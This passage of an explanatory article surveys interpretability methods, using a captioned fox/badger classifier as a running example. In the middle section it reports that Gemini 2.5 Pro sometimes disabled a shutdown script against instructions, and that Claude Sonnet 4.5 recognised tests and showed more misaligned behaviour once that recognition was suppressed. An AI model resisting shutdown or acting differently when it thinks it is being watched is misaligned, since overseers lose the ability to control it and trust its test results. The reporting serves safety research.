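| Which examples caused it? | Training-data attribution | Retrain with those examples changed, and with random ones changed | Changing these examples changes the behaviour in networks trained this way |

### Answers for the captioned photograph

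If the developer does not yet suspect the caption, a heatmap is the right place to start on the question about pixels. It may highlight the corner even if the caption has no overall effect. For example, if the white strip scores +3 and the black letters score −3, the two cancel, but a heatmap that shows only the size of the scores marks both as important.

Painting out the caption corrects this. If the "fox" score minus the "badger" score falls from 5 to 2, the caption supplied three of the five points, but the network would have answered "fox" without it. To find out whether the caption can decide an answer, the developer has to paste it onto images of badgers. A date stamp of the same size is a suitable control, because it shows whether any printed text would have the same effect.

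Examining one photograph also reveals little about the other 9,999. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) divides each image into meaningful regions, averages the heatmap within each region and collects the results in a table. In its experiments, this exposed shortcuts that appeared in only a small fraction of the images. According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), a shortcut in the test data inflates overall accuracy, so the developer should also compute accuracy separately for foxes without captions and for badgers with pasted ones.

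For the question about layers, the developer starts with a probe trained on images of foxes and badgers with and without captions. Suppose the probe detects the caption from activations at the corner positions with 99% accuracy in both layer 4 and layer 8, but copying those activations into a run without the caption restores 75% of the caption's effect in layer 4 and only 5% in layer 8. The probe alone would have made the two layers look equally important. By layer 8, the information that affects the output has probably moved to other positions. Copying corner activations from a run without the caption into a run with it would show whether the corner is still necessary at that layer.

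The final checkpoint doesn't show when the network learned the shortcut, so the developer measures the caption's effect at a series of checkpoints from training. If only the final checkpoint exists, retraining this small network takes about 25 minutes, though the new run may differ slightly from the old one.

The developer can look for the photographs responsible for the shortcut by ranking them with training-data attribution. The captioned foxes may rank first only because they resemble the test photograph, so the developer has to retrain without the captions to check. Painting over the same corner of every photograph removes the captions without creating the new shortcut that could arise if only foxes had a painted patch. If the caption no longer raises the "fox" score in several networks trained this way, the captions in the training data caused the shortcut.

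The order of the three questions matters. If pasting the caption onto badger images and painting it out of fox images both leave the output unchanged, there is no shortcut to locate in the layers or date to a point in training. If the caption does affect the output and the developer only wants a better classifier, they can skip the question about layers and retrain.

### Starting with the simplest test

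Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post from late 2025, similarly recommends that researchers studying language models pick a concrete task, try the simplest methods first and develop new ones only when those fail. The team had spent much of 2024 improving how well SAEs reconstructed activations, and concluded that this taught it little about what SAEs were good for. It now considers them useful for discovering the unexpected, but prefers a purpose-built dataset for a question researchers can already state.

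One investigation of a model's behaviour needed no access to the network's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems in a computer terminal when it learned that the machine would shut down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The model's written reasoning suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied.

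The changed prompt makes this convincing, because a model's written reasoning may not match the computation behind its answer. Barez and colleagues recommend testing a model's explanations of itself in the same way. If the model reports that it used some piece of information, the researcher should change that information and see whether the answer changes.

Simple methods can also work on activations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and directions from SAEs did no better. Nanda (2025) uses this case in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* to argue for judging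 methods by how well they perform on such tasks.

A method can perform well on a test task without serving its intended purpose. Google DeepMind's post gives the example of a lie detector that only detects when a model writes that it should lie. It would score well on a test with many such statements but miss strategic deception.

Supporters of what Barez and colleagues call ambitious interpretability argue that partial understanding can never rule out a hidden failure. In the comments under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic argues that choosing work by its foreseeable impact steers researchers away from deep science, because neither Newton nor Darwin could have predicted how their theories would be used. Another commenter replies that most progress comes from modest steps.

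That dispute is mainly about how to run a research field. For somebody choosing a method for one network, the argument about hidden failures matters most when they want to claim that something is absent. Painting out the caption can show that the classifier uses this shortcut, but no number of such tests can show that it uses no others. The ambitious programme can't yet rule out other shortcuts either, because its tools still fall far short of a complete account of a large model.

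### Starting with the course of learning

Naomi Saphra argued in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023) that researchers who study only the finished network can easily mistake a pleasing story for a useful analysis. A structure in the network may have lost the function it had earlier in training, much like the human tailbone. The selective neurons in image classifiers are an example.

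Interventions on the finished network do not fully establish whether a structure is responsible for an ability, as Saphra explains in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025). Switching off a neuron may ruin a model's French because the neuron interacts strongly with many other parts, rather than because it handles French. If the structure is responsible for the ability, the two should also appear together in training. Comparing training runs with many different random seeds gives further evidence, because a real link should hold across them.

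Training history was necessary in one case from Saphra's own work. Text classifiers trained with different seeds fell into clusters that generalised differently. It was impossible to tell from the final networks whether these were separate outcomes or whether one cluster contained slower runs that would eventually join the other. Checkpoints showed that networks near the centre of a cluster became more firmly part of it, while some others moved to the better cluster.

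Saphra concedes that causal claims still need interventions and that simple claims, such as which property activates a neuron, need only the finished network. Adding and removing the caption shows whether the deployed fox classifier relies on it, regardless of how the classifier was trained.

The training history matters more to someone who wants to improve the next network. Biderman and colleagues give the example of DALL-E 2, an image generator that drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO". OpenAI responded by secretly adding words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts, which made the pictures more varied but left the bias in the model. Covering the lower left corner of every photograph before classification would be a similar repair, and would stop working if the agency printed its caption somewhere else. Biderman and colleagues accept that such repairs are often necessary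 in the short term, but want developers to learn enough about training to prevent the problem.

Saphra advises repeating the analysis at several checkpoints, which is easy when they are available. This is a sensible second step for most claims about a layer, but a different first step usually takes less work.

### Training a network to be interpretable

The third position is that people should stop explaining finished networks and train inherently interpretable ones instead. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that ordinary training rewards only good predictions, so it does not ensure that a probe's direction affects the output or that the network responds meaningfully to a missing word. A method applied after training may find such structure, but there is no guarantee that it will.

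Their work at Guide Labs builds on the *concept bottleneck*, a layer whose units stand for named concepts. In their language model, Steerling-8B, this layer sits just before the output, and the score of each possible token is a sum:

score = Σ (contribution of each concept) + remainder

If "sports" contributes 2.5, "history" 1.0 and the remainder 0.5, the score is 4.0, and removing "sports" at this point lowers it by exactly 2.5. The model was also trained on texts with some tokens masked, so masking a word to measure its effect avoids a common weakness of occlusion, which is that it creates inputs unlike the training data.

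Madsen and colleagues call a model *inherently interpretable* for a given type of attribution if its training ensures five things:

- The scored variables are part of the computation that produces the output.
- The scores predict the effect of an intervention to within a stated tolerance.
- The intervention resembles something the model met in training.
- The human description of each variable is accurate.
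- The variables account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the model reports the remainder.

This does not make every neuron understandable, and the exact sum covers only the step from concepts to output. A concept can also encode information that its name doesn't indicate, which Madsen and colleagues call *concept leakage*. Their example is a "sports" variable that also encodes gender. Similarly, in a fox classifier trained on photographs where only the foxes have captions, the unit for "bushy tail" could come to respond to the caption. Steerling-8B's links to training data show which texts the model represents similarly, not which ones influenced it.

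Interpretable image classifiers do learn shortcuts. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), people look through the concepts two such models rely on and mark the irrelevant ones for removal. The advantage over an ordinary network is that an unwanted concept may appear in a list, though not if it is hidden inside another concept.

The main objection is the extra compute these techniques require. Google DeepMind's team saw no signs that it would fall enough to make them practical for the most capable models. In response, Madsen and colleagues report training runs across three orders of magnitude of compute, in which the loss of performance stayed small and did not grow. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. This is good evidence for models of up to 8 billion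 parameters, but applying it to larger models is extrapolation. Madsen and colleagues also had to build a system that labelled more than a trillion tokens with over 33,000 concepts.

This option is worth considering when a developer has not yet trained the model and knows which concepts people will ask about. It comes too late for a network already in use.

### Which explanations help people decide

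When the explanation is for another person, such as a ranger who has to accept or reject the classifier's labels, people's preferences are a weak guide to which method to use. In *How Can I Explain This to You?* (2020), Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues had 455 participants choose between pairs of explanations. For images, participants chose similar training examples in 89.6% of the comparisons that offered them. For short texts, they preferred the words highlighted by LIME. The study did not test whether either kind of explanation led to better decisions.

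Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested understanding directly. They showed 200 people graphs with a highlighted region and asked them to predict how a simulated AI would classify each graph. The highlighting overlapped with the part that really decided the class by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%:

| Overlap | Correct predictions (guessing gives 50%) |
|---|---|
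| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

The difference between the top two rows was inconclusive, so a small gain in a heatmap's accuracy may not help its readers. Even perfect heatmaps helped only some people, because they showed where to look but not whether the region held a peak or a valley, which was what mattered. At 55% overlap, 37% of participants still agreed that they understood how the AI worked, so asking users whether an explanation makes sense is a poor way to test it.

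Whether explanations improve decisions seems to depend on the task. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 people visual puzzles. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. When a heatmap or written explanation was added, accuracy was about the same (48.8%), but people were more confident. In a second study with 100 people, no type of explanation was significantly better than the AI's answer alone.

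Their third study used verbal reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, with 20 people in each group. The AI was right on 60% of the questions:

| What people saw | Accuracy | AI errors they corrected |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 48.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 47.0% | 35.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 55.5% | 36.2% |
| Answer and language model's explanation | 72.5% | 47.5% |

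The difference probably arose because readers can check a verbal argument step by step, whereas a heatmap over a puzzle gives them little to check. Even the best group missed more than half of the AI's errors.

Explanations can also make errors harder to catch. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed the AI more often when given explanations written by a language model, mostly in cases where the AI was wrong, and their accuracy hardly changed. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan and Wang (2026) report that recent user studies have not found the hoped-for improvement in how people use AI models.

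None of these studies covers a ranger sorting photographs, so the developer would have to run a small trial. The trial should include wrong labels, some caused by the caption, and measure how many the rangers correct with and without the explanation. A pair of results, "fox" with the caption and "badger" without it, may well be more useful to rangers than a heatmap, because it shows that the caption changes the model's answer.
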